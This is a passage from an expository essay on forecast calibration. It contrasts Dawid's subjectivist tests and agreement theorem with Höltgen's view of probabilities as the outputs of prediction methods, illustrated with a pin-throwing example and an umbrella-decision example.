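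*Subset calibration* also requires the forecasts to match the frequencies on any set of days chosen without using the weather or the forecaster's information. If we pick every second day, it rains on all of them or none of them, so a constant forecast of 50% fails, while a forecaster who announces 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry days passes.

That test can still miss a forecaster who ignores recent weather. Suppose each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, wet or dry. It will rain on about half the days in any long list of dates fixed in advance, so a constant forecast of 50% passes. But it rains on 80% of the days that follow a wet one. *Information-based calibration* therefore lets us pick days using anything the forecaster knew, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain, and requires the forecasts to match the frequencies on every such set.

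These are fair tests for a subjectivist because, as Dawid proved, coherent forecasters must themselves assign probability 1 to passing all of them. If their forecasts fail, something has happened that they were sure would not, and this discredits their whole set of opinions. Mr B can avoid a Dutch book while naming 0.05 for point up, but he will fail the first test if he keeps naming 0.05 and the pin keeps landing point up 62% of the time.

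### When two good forecasters must agree

Dawid showed that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every test based on it, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero.

The proof starts by supposing that one forecaster's probability was at least 0.05 higher than the other's on infinitely many days. Both sets of forecasts come from the shared information, so we can use that information to pick out those days. The first forecaster's average over those days is at least 0.05 above the second's. The proportion of rainy days can't match both averages, so at least one forecaster must fail a test. Roth and Tolbert use a similar argument for finite groups of patients.

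This agreement is stronger than Clara and Daniel's because the forecasters only have to share information and pass the tests. They don't have to share a judgement about which results are alike, as Clara and Daniel had to. Such agreement is probably the closest a subjectivist can come to the "right" probability of an event.

The right probability depends on the information available, though. A forecaster with a barometer can pass every test based on barometer readings while giving different forecasts from someone who knows only which past days were wet. On the days when the less informed forecaster announces 40%, the better informed one's forecasts will vary but average 40%. Similarly, 0.62 may be a good probability for someone who knows only the pin's record, even if a high-speed camera and difficult calculations in mechanics would let somebody else predict each throw almost exactly.

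The agreement also holds only in the limit. Changing a million forecasts makes no difference to whether an endless series of them passes, so the theorem doesn't determine a probability for throw 1,001 or any other single throw. The result also depends on the order in which we arrange the events, and there may be no natural order when many students take many exams.

There is also no general way to compute the forecasts. For any method, it could happen that it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The method would then fail badly on at least one of two sets of days, those with forecasts below 50% and the rest. Real weather doesn't depend on the forecasts like this, but the example shows that no method works whatever happens. Höltgen mentions a partial solution that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found in 1998. A forecaster who partly randomizes the forecasts can almost guarantee probability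 calibration, though such methods often forecast little more than the average frequency of rain.

Dawid concludes that if a person's past forecasts have done well on a good range of tests, others have some reason to trust that person's probability for the next event. He says they shouldn't ask how close it is to the true individual risk, because "there are no such things" as true individual risks.

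### Probabilities as the output of a method

Höltgen agrees that there are no true probabilities to discover, but he doesn't think probabilities are degrees of belief either. On his account, every probability is the output of a *prediction method*, in which someone describes the situation using only some of the facts and then applies a rule that turns the description into a number.

The probability assigned to the next throw of the pin depends on how the throw is described and which rule is used, so it is not a property of the throw itself. If the description is "a throw of this pin" and the rule is to use the observed proportion, the probability is 0.62. With the description "a throw of this pin onto felt", the same rule gives 0.70. Laplace's rule with the first description gives 0.6198.

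Höltgen treats casino probabilities the same way. A gambler who gives each number on a roulette wheel the same probability describes the wheel as symmetrical and ignores the ball's speed. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted results better than equal probabilities do, and used it in casinos. If a better description of the same wheel gives different probabilities, then Bowater's symmetry probabilities also depend on what people choose to leave out.

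Höltgen separates probability from belief mainly because a simple machine could take measurements, compute a probability and act on it, yet few people would say it has beliefs. He accepts that probabilities can describe people's degrees of belief, but he judges probabilities by whether they are calibrated on the events that matter to someone's decisions.

His example is a person deciding each morning whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day costs 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet without one costs 3. Otherwise there is no cost. If the probability of rain is p, the expected cost is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it. The umbrella is therefore the better choice when

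1 − p < 3p, which means p > 0.25.

Suppose the forecast chance of rain is 50% on 60 days and 10% on another 40, and that carrying the umbrella needlessly counts as a loss of 1 and getting wet as a loss of 3. The person takes the umbrella on the 60 days and expects to carry it needlessly on 30 of them, for a loss of 30. They leave it at home on the other 40 days and expect to get wet on four of them, for a loss of 12. If the forecasts are calibrated on both sets of days, the actual total loss will be exactly 42, although nobody could have named the wet days in advance. Taking the umbrella every day would have led to a loss of 66, and never taking it would have led to a loss of 102.

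If it had rained on 16 of the 40 days with a forecast of 10%, the person would have lost 48 on those days instead of 12, and would have done better to carry the umbrella. Checking the forecasts for coherence wouldn't have revealed the error, because a forecaster who wrongly announces 10% for rain and 90% for no rain is still coherent. This is a good argument for caring about more than coherence, although Dawid's subjectivist also cares about more than coherence.

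Calibration isn't enough for good decisions either. It rained on 34 of the 100 days in the first version of the example, so a forecaster who announced 34% every day would have been calibrated. But the person would then have carried the umbrella every day, for a loss of 66, whereas perfect forecasts would have reduced the loss to zero. Höltgen shows that 0.25 is the best threshold for using a given set of calibrated forecasts. The best pattern is always to carry the umbrella on exactly the wet days, so he doesn't claim that the threshold beats every other pattern.

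### A decision that comes only once

All of this depends on having many decisions with similar stakes. A single forecast can be close to calibrated only if it is close to 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.62 for the next throw, for example, will be off by either 0.38 or 0.62.

Höltgen concedes that a person choosing a treatment for breast cancer can't rely on calibration, and that it may not make sense to put numbers on how good or bad the outcomes are. He suggests judging the policy behind such a choice instead of the single act, and says that people with few decisions and high stakes may be right to be more cautious than the expected losses imply. He also thinks that good past calibration gives a person some reason, perhaps a weak one, to expect a single event more confidently when its probability is higher.

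That last suggestion takes him back towards the view he wanted to leave. Most sets of forecasts from a calibrated method may be nearly calibrated, but the person facing one operation still has to judge whether this forecast is like the earlier ones. The method's past successes can't establish that it is, for the same reason that the first 1,000 throws can't rule out a change on the next. Anyone who trusts the method enough to act on its number in this case has a degree of belief in Ramsey's sense.
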